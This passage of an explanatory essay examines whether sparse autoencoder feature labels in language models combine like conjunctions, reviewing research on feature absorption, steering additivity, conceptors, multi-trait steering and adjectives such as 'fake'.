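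Adding an adjective could make a noun lose features in the same way. If an SAE has a feature for rusty tools whose direction includes the general "tools" direction, "rusty shovel" may activate that feature without activating the "tools" feature. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer represents the property. This matters most when someone relies on a feature to detect something like deception.

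Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause of their losses. Their Gemma SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features, which encourages the SAE to keep general features and reduces absorption. If absorption were the main cause, these SAEs should have behaved differently from the others, but the overall trends were similar. This argument is not very strong, because the other types of SAE were all on other models, and a difference between the models could have hidden a difference between the SAEs.

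### Splitting and composed features

In feature splitting, several specific features in a larger dictionary replace a general feature in a small one. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This needn't mislead anyone, since the two features together cover the words starting with that letter. Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps that a reader couldn't guess from the label.

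Splitting could still produce losses in the adjective test. Suppose a large dictionary has one feature for shovels mentioned without a description and another for described shovels. Adding "yellow" would then switch off the first and switch on the second. Bolik and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found broadly similar trends with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features for the Gemma models. This is mild evidence against splitting as the explanation, because larger dictionaries should split features more.

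Large SAEs can also merge features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only the "blue square" feature. The penalty on feature activity favours the larger set. In such an SAE, a "square" feature that is active on the bare noun could be inactive on "blue square", even though the phrase still describes a square.

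To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. It split each direction into a sum of simpler parts, about four on average. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, contained parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts don't always form a conjunction. The feature for the Android operating system contained parts for mobile phones and operating systems, but also one for Californian cities, which doesn't apply to Android.

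Leask and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct dictionary size and that researchers should choose one to suit their task. If so, whether the features of "blue square" include those of "square" depends on the SAE as well as the language model.

### Features that act in clusters

Some features are easier to understand as a group. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features that are active together more often than chance would predict. If two independent features are active on 10% and 5% of tokens, for example, both should be active on 0.5%. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, they found clusters of features that occurred together much more often than chance would predict.

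One cluster in GPT-2 had a feature for each day of the week and an eighth feature that, examined alone, also seemed to mean "Tuesday". But the eighth feature was active alongside the "Friday" feature when the "Friday" token had no space before it. A reader who combined the two labels would conclude that the token meant both Tuesday and Friday. The eighth feature's label was misleading because the feature's role was clear only from its combinations with the others.

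In Gemma-2-2B, a cluster of features active on the word "of" included one for "some of" and one for "all of". Both were active on phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of", and their relative strengths indicated how large the quantity was. If we read the label "all of" as a statement about the quantity, it is false for "almost all of". A list of active features also omits their relative strengths, which distinguished "many of" from "almost all of".

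An adjective might change the balance within a cluster and push its weaker members below the threshold. This would fit the finding that many of the features lost in Gemma were near zero, but Bolik and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Clarke and colleagues also found that clusters became smaller and less common as dictionaries grew, and that most features in the clusters still made sense individually. Clusters may therefore explain fewer of the losses in very large dictionaries.

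### What about "fake" and "former"?

Bolik and colleagues used only ordinary adjectives, so features can fail to add up even where the words do.

No published study appears to have repeated the test with adjectives like "fake" or "former". Ross and colleagues note that most earlier computational work on combining adjectives and nouns didn't discuss privative adjectives. They tested language models on adjectives including "fake" and "counterfeit", but recorded the models' answers, not their features. The closest work on internal states is by Dhar and colleagues, whose examples include "alleged thief". Their probes usually worked best in the middle layers, but the probes don't show which SAE features an adjective switches on or off.

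To show that a model represents a fake gun as not being a real one, such a test would have to find that "fake" removes more of the noun's features than ordinary adjectives do, or that it removes different ones. Suppose that the feature "references to firearms or guns" is active on "gun" but not on "fake gun". The meaning of "fake" might not be the reason, since "yellow gun" might switch the feature off too. If the feature stayed on, that wouldn't show that the model treats the fake gun as real, since later layers could still take "fake" into account.

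### Do features have meanings of their own?

The conjunctive reading treats each feature's meaning as fixed. This resembles atomism, the view that each meaningful unit has its meaning independently of the others. Holism is the rival view that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions.

Grindrod argues that the way researchers produce features suggests atomism. An SAE picks out a fixed number of directions and a labelling model describes them one by one, which produces a flat list with little about how the features are related. But Grindrod doesn't think this makes features the basic parts of meaning, because many are too specific and absorption can produce odd ones, such as a feature for women's names other than "Lily".

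He also discusses an older problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" consists of "coloured" and something else, we should be able to remove "coloured" and keep the rest. But whatever is left either still picks out red things, which are all coloured, or doesn't seem to be a possible meaning. Features also come in degrees, and if "royal" is part of the meaning of "king", it is hard to say what "king" would mean with half as much "royal".

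Grindrod defends a form of holism in which a word's meaning depends on how similar it is to other words. Two models can represent a word in the same way as long as it has the same neighbours in both, even if their activations have different numbers of dimensions. He suggests adding features to this network of similarities alongside the words. Features with similar meanings also lie closer together, as those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall do in Claude 3 Sonnet.

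A network of features works only if the features can be counted, because it needs separate points to connect. Directions are continuous, so there is always another one between any two. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning. This is plausible but doesn't settle which features belong in the network. If Leask and colleagues are right that different dictionary sizes give different, equally legitimate sets of features, there may be no single list to use, though Grindrod considers their argument preliminary.

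The lost features don't refute atomism, because a feature could mean "shovel" every time it is active and still be off on many shovels. The extra "Tuesday" feature is a better counterexample, since what it indicates depends on whether the feature for another day is active. But holism like Grindrod's wouldn't make the conjunctive reading work. A reader could know that a "fake" feature is close to "counterfeit" and far from "yellow" and still not know what the feature does to "gun".

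## Can the joint effect of several features be predicted from each one alone?

Researchers can measure how one feature changes the effect of another by removing each feature separately from a model's activations, then removing both together, and comparing the model's behaviour. If the effects are additive, removing both changes the behaviour by the sum of the separate changes.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested this on a large scale. The features' individual effects predicted their joint effect well when the features were already active in a prompt, but much less well when the researchers added them to the activations, as in steering.

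### Keeping some features and removing others

For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala chose one token in one layer and took the 16 features with the highest activations there. They kept some of the 16 and subtracted the rest:

$$\mathbf{x}(S) = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of features they kept, and the sum covers the rest of the 16. Everything else in the activations stayed the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Keeping all 16 features therefore leaves the model unchanged.

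The later layers then ran on the altered activations, and the researchers recorded the model's behaviour as a single number, $g(S)$. For subject-verb agreement, $g(S)$ was the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect forms of the verb. The other five behaviours were copying a name, choosing a pronoun to fit a biography, completing a factual statement, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, and comparing numbers.

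Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets. The researchers measured 384 of them for each prompt, used 256 to estimate the features' effects and tested the estimates on the other 128.

### A two-feature example

Suppose there are only two features, A and B, and the model gives the responses in the middle column.

| Features kept | Measured response | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
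| A | 2 | 2.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 |
| A and B | 4 | 3.75 |

The interaction term compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

$$g(A,B) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\text{neither}) = 4 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 1$$

Suppose feature A alone raises the response by 2 and feature B alone raises it by 1, but together they raise it by 4. If their effects were additive, the total would be 3, so the interaction is the extra 1.

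Sixteen features form 120 pairs and many larger groups, so Ma and colleagues summarize all the interactions in one number, the SAE Additivity Residual. They find the best additive fit, which is the formula that gives each feature a fixed effect and comes closest to the measured responses. The residual is then

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{mean squared error of the best additive fit}}{\text{variance of the responses}}$$

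A residual of 0 means the effects are perfectly additive, and a residual of 1 means the individual effects explain none of the variance in the responses. In the example, the best fit starts at −0.25 and adds 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B. It misses every response by 0.25, so its mean squared error is 0.0625. The variance of the responses is 2.1875, so the residual is 0.0625/2.1875, or about 0.029.

The residual can therefore be small even when the interaction is large. In the example, a quarter of the joint response comes from the interaction, but the residual is under 3%.

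The best additive fit also uses the joint response. It gives A an effect of 2.5, the average of A's effect without B (2) and with B (3), and predicts a joint response of 3.75, close to the true value of 4. Adding the effects measured by testing each feature alone predicts only 3. The fit's residual therefore shows how well an additive formula can do at best, and predictions from features tested one at a time may be less accurate.

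### Features that are already active

The researchers tested the six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so individual effects explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variation.

The effects may have been additive only because the later layers were nearly linear for changes of this size, in which case any set of directions would have given additive effects, not just the SAE's features. To test this, the researchers mixed the 16 features' contributions into 16 new vectors, each a blend of many features. The new vectors had the same sum as the originals and spanned the same space. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median residual was 0.0218 with the SAE's features and 0.1196 with the blends.

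The SAE's features had a lower residual than arbitrary directions in the same space in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Blending keeps the mean squared size of the removals the same, so smaller removals can't explain the difference. SAE features are therefore better units for predicting behaviour. But the advantage was sometimes tiny. For comparing numbers in Mistral, the residual was 0.0646 with SAE features and 0.0656 with the blended directions.

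These results come from fairly late layers, and effects were usually less additive in early ones. For copying a name in Mistral, the residual was 0.18 at layer 8 and 0.02 at layer 24. The blends mostly showed the same trend. Effects are probably more additive in late layers because fewer nonlinear layers follow them.

People choosing between combinations of features may only need to know which combinations have the largest effects, so Ma and colleagues also compared the predicted order of the test subsets with their actual order. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same. The average correlation was 0.9782 with individual effects alone, and adding a term for every pair of features raised it only to 0.9959.

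Still, predictions based on individual effects sometimes got the direction of change wrong, which would matter in practice. For about 9% of subsets, removing the other features was predicted to strengthen the behaviour but weakened it, or the reverse. Including the effects of pairs reduced this to about 5%.

An SAE that reconstructs activations better doesn't necessarily have features that are more additive. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often predictions from individual effects got the direction of change wrong.

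### Features added for steering

For the steering test, the researchers used features that *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) had selected to improve a model's exam results. In each layer, *CorrSteer* selected the feature whose activity correlated best with correct answers, then added its direction with a strength equal to the feature's average activation when the model answered correctly.

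MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. Steering Llama-3.1 8B with 31 features, one per layer, raised its accuracy on the exam from 32.13% to 34.71%. Using only the five features that had each improved accuracy when used alone in a validation test raised it slightly more, to 35.08%.

Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 of the 31 features, using half to estimate the effects and half to test the estimates. For each combination, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions. Individual effects predicted the order of the combinations by accuracy with a rank correlation of only 0.5874, and adding the effects of pairs raised it to 0.7790. The additivity residual was 0.64, far higher than for features already active in a prompt.

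Even pairs didn't always help. They raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law.

Part of the difference between the two tests may come from using accuracy as the measure. Suppose that a wrong option's score is 1 point higher than the right option's, and that features A and B each add 0.6 to the right option's score. Neither feature alone changes the answer, but together they add 1.2 and the model answers correctly. Their effects on accuracy are therefore not additive, even though their effects on the score are.

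Another difference is that the 16 active features were all in one layer, while the steering features were in 16 different layers, from layer 12 to layer 30. Adding a direction at layer 12 changes the activations in later layers, where the experimenter adds the other directions.

Adding features also raised the residual more in the steering test. In a smaller sample of combinations, the residual rose from 0.26 with six steering features to 0.66 with ten. In the number-comparison task in Gemma-3 1B, where the features were already active, the same increase raised the residual only from 0.046 to 0.063.

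Steering may also create combinations of features that rarely occur in ordinary text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that researchers find features by observing them but use them by intervening on them. Two accounts of a feature's effect can fit the observations equally well and still predict different results from an intervention that puts the model in a state outside those observations.

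A single feature's effect can change with the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that steering effects vary between inputs and sometimes go in the opposite direction to the intended one. An effect measured on one set of prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect on another, even when only one feature is steered.

Because the two tests differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them which difference matters most. Nor can we conclude that adding features is always less predictable than removing them.

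### Disjoint features and independent features

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that steering with two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B using generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. To steer a model, they set a feature to five times its highest value. They then used probes on the last layer to measure the change in each concept's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the concept is present and the probability that it is absent.

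The sum of the two separate changes predicted the joint change with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The researchers call two features disjoint if their effects add in this way, and independent if steering with one doesn't affect the other's concept.

Features can be disjoint without being independent. Suppose that steering changes the log-odds as follows:

| Steering with | Change for "science" | Change for "positive sentiment" |
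|---|---|---|
| Science feature | +3 | +1 |
| Positive feature | +0.5 | +2 |
| Both | +3.5 | +3 |

The bottom row is the sum of the other two, so the features are disjoint. But they aren't independent, because steering towards science also makes the sentiment more positive.

Many of the real features had side effects like these. Mueller and colleagues divided each feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, the average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.32, depending on the SAE. At 0.25, the unrelated changes add up to four times the intended change. A few features were much more selective.

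Someone who looked only at when these features were active would not have expected this, since most of them responded mainly to one concept.

The researchers take disjointness to mean that two features affect separate parts of the model's activations. Passing the additivity test is weak evidence of disjointness, because even two features with the same direction would have perfectly additive effects if the later layers responded linearly to the changes.

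The test was also easier than the exam because it used two features in one layer and simple sentences, and it measured log-odds, which have no threshold like the one between a wrong and a right answer. Still, it shows that steering effects can add almost exactly.

### Can steering switch on unrelated features?

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, argues that adding many features together will switch on features that nobody chose. When an experimenter adds $k$ directions, an inactive feature with direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ receives an input of

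$$\mathbf{d}_j \cdot (\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{d}_k)$$

The argument assumes that the directions are random and have length 1. In a model with $n$ units per layer, each of the $k$ products is then close to zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their sum has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows as the experimenter adds more features. The inactive feature switches on if its input exceeds a threshold.

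Zhou's experiment used a model with 4,096 units per layer, an SAE with 32,768 features, and a threshold of about 0.1. Under the assumptions above, adding two features gives a standard deviation of 0.022, and the expected number of unrelated features that switch on is about 0.1. Adding ten gives a standard deviation of 0.049, and the expected number rises to about 700.

ReLU increases the interference because it discards negative inputs that could otherwise cancel positive ones. Interference also increases when the directions overlap more than random ones would. Zhou concludes that steering by addition fails beyond some critical number of features.

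I don't think the derivation supports a specific limit. With eight features per unit, as in the experiment, neither version of Zhou's formula for the critical number has a solution. One requires the square root of a negative number, and the other contains a term greater than 5 in a sum that has to equal 1. Zhou also argues that random variation in how much the directions overlap increases the average interference, but this argument treats the square root as a convex function when it is concave.

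The random model probably exaggerates the interference too. The SAE in the experiment had about 40 active features at an ordinary token. If each had a strength of about 1, the calculation above would predict that roughly 5,000 unrelated features would also be active. Training evidently helps the encoder avoid much of this interference.

Zhou tested the argument on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. The test used about 500 features of a vision-language model, with labels such as "red" and "cylinder". Zhou added random selections of these features together and ran each sum through the SAE. As the number of features in the sum grew, activity in the unselected features rose abruptly, at a somewhat smaller number than Zhou expected for random directions.

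This measures only what the SAE detects, so the model's answers might still be sensible after a large steering intervention, even if someone reading the labels would find many that don't belong. Zhou suggests that a model's MLPs may remove some of the interference. The argument also gives little reason to worry about steering with only two features, unless their directions overlap a lot with those of other features.

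### Why additive effects don't justify "and"

Even if the effects of two features are perfectly additive, that doesn't justify joining their labels with "and", because additivity is calculated from measured effects without using the labels. For example, one of the exam features has a label about dates and times, and another has a label about "expressions of passion and enthusiasm". If their effects on accuracy added exactly, that wouldn't show that the model's answers expressed enthusiasm about dates.

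The same is true of "fake gun". Suppose we measure the model's score for "trigger" as the next word. The firearms feature might raise it by 2, the inauthenticity feature by 0.5, and both together by 2.5. These effects are additive, even though the object described may be a piece of plastic rather than a firearm.

In fact, a response that depends on a conjunction is not additive. Suppose the response is 1 if features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. The interaction term is

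$$1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$$

and the additivity residual is 1/3. By contrast, the formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(g - k)$ for whether a gun fires is 1 only when the "gun" feature is present without the "not real" feature, so the interaction term is

$$0 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -1$$

The residual is again 1/3. It is the same whether a response requires both features or one feature cancels the other, because squaring the errors removes the sign of the interaction.

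The sign distinguishes the two cases only if the measured number depends on whether the gun is real. The score for "trigger" probably doesn't depend on that, since stories about fake guns mention triggers too. Someone has to read the model's output to find out whether steering with both features produces a fake gun, or a real gun and a forged passport.

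## Does steering two features produce what their labels say together?

When people do read the output, they sometimes find both labels in it, joined in a sensible way. The neatest examples come from *SAEVerbalizer*, which writes labels from feature directions. Its developers trained a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters to complete the sentence "The target concept is:" while they add a feature's direction to its activations. For a joint injection, they add two directions, each at half the usual strength. They give seven examples:

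| Label of one feature | Label of the other | Label for both |
|---|---|---|
| love and enthusiasm | coffee and its contexts | love of coffee |
| river names and descriptions | overflowing | river overflow |
| morning time | coffee and its contexts | morning coffee |
| fragrant scents and aromas | coffee and its contexts | coffee and its aroma |
| firmware updates and security | version numbers | software version numbers |
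| exhaustion and fatigue | deadlines and timeframes | deadlines and exhaustion |
| symptoms of conditions | assessment and assessment tools | assessment and symptom |

On the topic reading, these are good results, because a text about the love of coffee is about both love and coffee. On the predicate reading, none of the seven is clearly a conjunction. Love of coffee is not coffee, and the overflow of a river is not a river. "Deadlines and exhaustion" lists two things instead of describing one thing that is both. "Morning coffee" comes closest, since it is at least a kind of coffee.

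In most of the examples, the model's output relates the two concepts in a way that neither label specifies. The injected vector can't specify the relation either, because the order in which two vectors are added doesn't change their sum. This isn't a problem with "love" and "coffee", since coffee can only be the thing loved. But if the labels were "fear" and "children", the same sum would have to represent both fear felt by children and fear of children.

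The developers selected these examples and don't report how often joint injection works. Halving the strength probably didn't matter much, since single features got almost equally good labels at half strength. By 2024, people had already gotten similar results by applying several feature edits to a sentence embedding (one vector for the whole sentence) and decoding it into text that showed all the edits.

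### From China's currency to Nigeria's capital

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a combined intervention succeeds. They steered Gemma 2 2B with groups of SAE features that are active together across several layers. For example, they asked the model for China's currency, switched off the groups for "China" and "currency", and amplified the groups for "Nigeria" and "capital". The model's most likely answer was "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria.

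| Task | New subject | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two changes succeeded or failed independently, both would succeed about 89%, 74% and 11% of the time. The measured rates are fairly close to these, although the comparison is rough because the researchers tuned the steering strengths separately. The 19% for verbs comes mostly from one easy relation, giving a word's first letter. Steering towards the past tense or the antonym of a new verb never worked.

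"Abuja" again expresses a relation between two things, since it is the capital of Nigeria. The labels were also little help in finding the groups. In the groups found with prompts about Spain, none of the features' descriptions mentioned Spain, and some groups for translation languages had descriptions about programming. Deng and colleagues therefore chose groups largely by what happened when they switched them off. Their success shows that groups of features can combine predictably, but someone searching by label would have missed some of the groups.

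In one of the failures, the researchers asked the model for the Spanish word for "fish", switched off the "fish" group and amplified the "run" group. The model should have answered with the Spanish word for "run", but it gave the Spanish word for "river".

Deng and colleagues suggest that other water-related features stayed active after they switched off the "fish" group, and that these combined with "run", which is something rivers do. When they steered from "fish" to "here", the model gave the Spanish and German words for "sea". They describe this as anecdotal evidence, but something similar happened with verbs. When they asked for an antonym of "break" and steered towards a capitalized "include", the model answered "Exclude", apparently because the request for an antonym was still having an effect.

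Even if we know exactly what two features do, the prompt can activate other features that change the result. "River" is a reasonable blend of "run" and what was left of "fish", but nobody could have predicted it from the label "run" alone.

### A disclaimer feature that removes disclaimers

The result of steering also depends on its strength. People usually check a label by steering with one feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied both the strength and the number of features, mainly in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They looked at features that are active when the model answers questions such as "What fascinates you?"

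They had labelled one of these features "AI self-disclaimer" because many of the texts that most strongly activated it began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then steered the model with this feature while asking it eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
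| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Answers without heavy repetition | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

Adding more of this feature produced fewer disclaimers, the opposite of what one would expect from its label. At +500, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with phrases like "I am deep in contemplation and introspection".

Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, so this new voice was seldom fluent. The result was clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where subtracting a feature with a similar label made the model write as "we" in all 36 answers, compared with two of 36 without steering. Most of the steered answers were as fluent as usual.

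The original label may be part of the problem. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed the Qwen feature's top texts to two other labelling models, both labelled it as introspective reflection instead of disclaimers, which fits the philosophical voice much better. We don't know how common such switches are. A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other convincing case, but strong steering made Qwen so repetitive that the search could easily have missed some.

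### Three suppressions and a tomato soup

The same researchers subtracted three features labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". When they subtracted any one alone at a strength of 500, Qwen could still write a recipe for tomato soup and explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three at that strength, the answers often kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented words and codes. One began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave the level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

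Nothing in the labels suggests that subtracting all three features would make text unreadable, since a recipe doesn't need philosophy of mind, disclaimers or wonder at the cosmos. The results for pairs of features also gave little indication of this. When the researchers subtracted only two of the three, most recipes and tyre instructions were still readable, though every pair ruined an explanation of how a car engine works.

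One possible explanation is that subtracting three vectors simply changes the activations more. Each direction has length 1, and the cosines between them are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2\,(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

At a strength of 500, the total change has a length of about 956, nearly twice that of a single feature at the same strength. A fair comparison therefore needs changes of about the same size. For each of these, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted the answers that contained placeholder codes:

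| What they subtracted | Answers with codes |
|---|---|
| The three features, strength 500 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, strength 1000 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions, strength 1000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features, strength 500 | 0 of 360 |

Size alone doesn't explain the codes. The difference from random directions is probably larger than it looks, because several of the six random cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The difference from the philosophy feature alone is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (4.8% to 18.7% for the three features and 0.2% to 6.0% for the single one).

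Steering can also damage answers in ways other than producing codes. A standard check for repeated words and very short answers flagged 4.2% of answers steered with the three features, 8.5% with random directions, and between 8% and 54% with the other sets of three. The three features therefore caused an unusual kind of damage, but not clearly more damage than the alternatives.

The size of the change explains more of the damage in Llama-3.1 8B. Subtracting three features damaged 21% of the answers to everyday requests, while subtracting one at the same strength damaged none. But subtracting more of the single feature, so that the two changes were about equal in size, damaged 12.5%. With only 24 answers in each group, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

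Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that Qwen needs at least one of its three features to fill a text with sensible content, and that each can stand in for the others. I doubt that the experiment shows this. The researchers chose these features because they are much more active on introspective answers than on recipes, so they were probably barely active on the recipe. Subtracting a fixed amount would then push the activations to values that ordinary text never produces. Setting the features' own activations to zero would better test whether the model needs them.

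With the three features added, philosophical words appeared in 32 of 36 answers about soup, engines and tyres, and the standard check flagged none of them. But every answer was heavily repetitive, and the variety of words had fallen to about a third of its normal level. Counting keywords alone would make the steering look successful when it had failed.

### AND and NOT for subspaces

Adding directions may be too crude a way to combine two concepts, and another operation might represent "and" better. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses matrices called conceptors, each of which represents a concept by a subspace, or set of directions, instead of a single direction. Conceptors have their own versions of AND and NOT.

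To make a conceptor for sentiment, they ran a model on 100 pairs of positive and negative sentences and computed the correlation matrix $R$ of the activations. The conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If the activations have average squared size $\sigma$ along one of the main directions of $R$, the conceptor multiplies that direction by

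$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \alpha^{-2}}$$

This is close to 1 for directions that the sentences use heavily and close to 0 for those they hardly use. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the conceptor keeps overall. To steer, the researchers multiply the model's activations by the conceptor, sometimes mixing the result with the original activations.

The logical operations are

$$\neg C = I - C \qquad\qquad C_A \wedge C_B = (C_A^{-1} + C_B^{-1} - I)^{-1}$$

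Suppose that both conceptors have the same main directions. For a direction that A multiplies by $a$ and B multiplies by $b$, AND then multiplies it by $1/(1/a + 1/b - 1)$. Two cases show what this does:

| A keeps | B keeps | A AND B keeps | A AND NOT B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The AND of two conceptors keeps a direction only if both concepts use it, so it is closer to "what the two concepts have in common" than to the "and" that joins two labels. "Yellow" and "shovel" could well use almost entirely different directions, in which case AND would keep very little, although there are plenty of yellow shovels. To represent a yellow shovel, a model would need the directions of both words, which OR keeps.

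The researchers measured the overlap between two concepts' subspaces on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). They tested political leaning with sentiment, which overlap little (0.19), and views on abortion with views on LGBTQ rights, which overlap more (0.50). For each pair, they gave Gemma-2-2B a set of 300 multiple-choice questions with four options. One option fitted both concepts, two each fitted one concept, and one was neutral.

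AND raised the probability of the "both" option from 0.26 to 0.32 for politics and sentiment, and from 0.29 to 0.34 for abortion and LGBTQ rights. The researchers had expected it to work better for the second pair, which overlaps more, but the gain was no larger. For politics and sentiment, the model didn't choose the "both" option more often. These figures come from the best settings the researchers found for each method, so they probably overstate how well the methods usually work.

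AND NOT was more selective. Keeping abortion while suppressing LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the "abortion only" option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered "LGBTQ only" from 0.31 to 0.22. Keeping sentiment while suppressing politics raised "sentiment only" from 0.27 to 0.33, with most of the increase coming from the neutral option.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested only these two pairs, and neither includes a word like "fake". Their NOT operation wouldn't be enough to represent it. If "gun" multiplies a direction by 0.9, "gun AND NOT gun" multiplies it by only 0.10, which removes the gun's shape along with its function, but a fake gun keeps the shape. An experimenter would need one conceptor for looking like a gun and another for working as one, and would have to know in advance that "fake" affects them differently.

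### More traits, weaker effects

Steering toward two traits can fail to produce both, even when one text can have both, as an email can be formal and full of rhetorical questions. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, July 2026) reports tests of 36 steering vectors, most of them for style, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each vector was the average activation on texts with a trait minus the average on texts without it, rather than an SAE feature.

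Compared with steering for one trait, steering for two at once lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the model and the method. One trait was often much stronger than the other. With four traits, most methods produced no sign of the traits on average.

Some of the loss comes from sharing out the strength. One of their methods scales every vector to length 1 and uses the average. With $n$ traits, each vector then has only $1/n$ of the strength it would have alone, and if the vectors are perpendicular, their average has length

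$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With four traits, each therefore gets a quarter of the strength, and the total change is half as large. This would explain why, as the researchers added traits with this method, the text became more coherent but the traits faded. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength to compensate. But methods that kept more of each vector's strength tended to make the text incoherent, so there may be no strength at which all four traits appear in readable text.

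If a model steered towards "formal" and "rhetorical questions" shows only one of them, that is a limit on steering rather than a problem with the labels. "Formal and full of rhetorical questions" can still be a good description of other emails.

### What should "fake" and "weapon" produce?

None of these experiments combined a feature like "fake" with one like "weapon", so what follows is prediction. Suppose that we steer a story with a feature for inauthenticity and another for weapons, and that the model combines them as English combines the words "fake weapon". The theories of "fake" then lead to somewhat different expectations:

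| Theory | What the story should contain |
|---|---|
| Partee | A replica that still counts as a weapon in a stretched sense, so the weapons feature can stay active |
| Del Pinal | Something that someone made to look like a weapon, with the barrel and trigger but no shooting |
| Guerrini | An imitation that isn't a weapon, or a working weapon that imitates a particular make |
| Coulson and Fauconnier | Someone who wants a victim to believe in a threat, whatever the object is |

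A robber with a plastic pistol would fit all four, so an ordinary crime story wouldn't help us choose between them. A story about a dealer who sells copies of a famous brand of pistol would help more. If the copies fire, they are like the copied Rolex and fit Partee's and Guerrini's theories but not Del Pinal's.

Steering can't test the phrase "fake fake gun", Guerrini's main evidence. If $\mathbf{d}_F$ is the direction for inauthenticity and $\mathbf{d}_G$ the direction for guns, adding the first one twice gives

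$$\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{d}_G = 2\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{d}_G$$

which is the same as doubling its strength. The model receives the same vector whether the experimenter meant a fake fake gun, which can be a real one, or just a very unconvincing fake.

Subtracting a feature for authenticity may not work either, because the reverse of a direction doesn't necessarily have the opposite meaning. In *SAEVerbalizer*, reversing a feature labeled "lessons learned" produced the label "lesson plan".

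A story with a real revolver and a forged passport instead wouldn't count against any of the four theories, because adding two directions at every token doesn't specify which thing is fake. Adding the inauthenticity direction only at the word "gun" would match the phrase more closely, but the model might still make the man holding the gun the fake.

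## What may an auditor infer from two safety-relevant labels?

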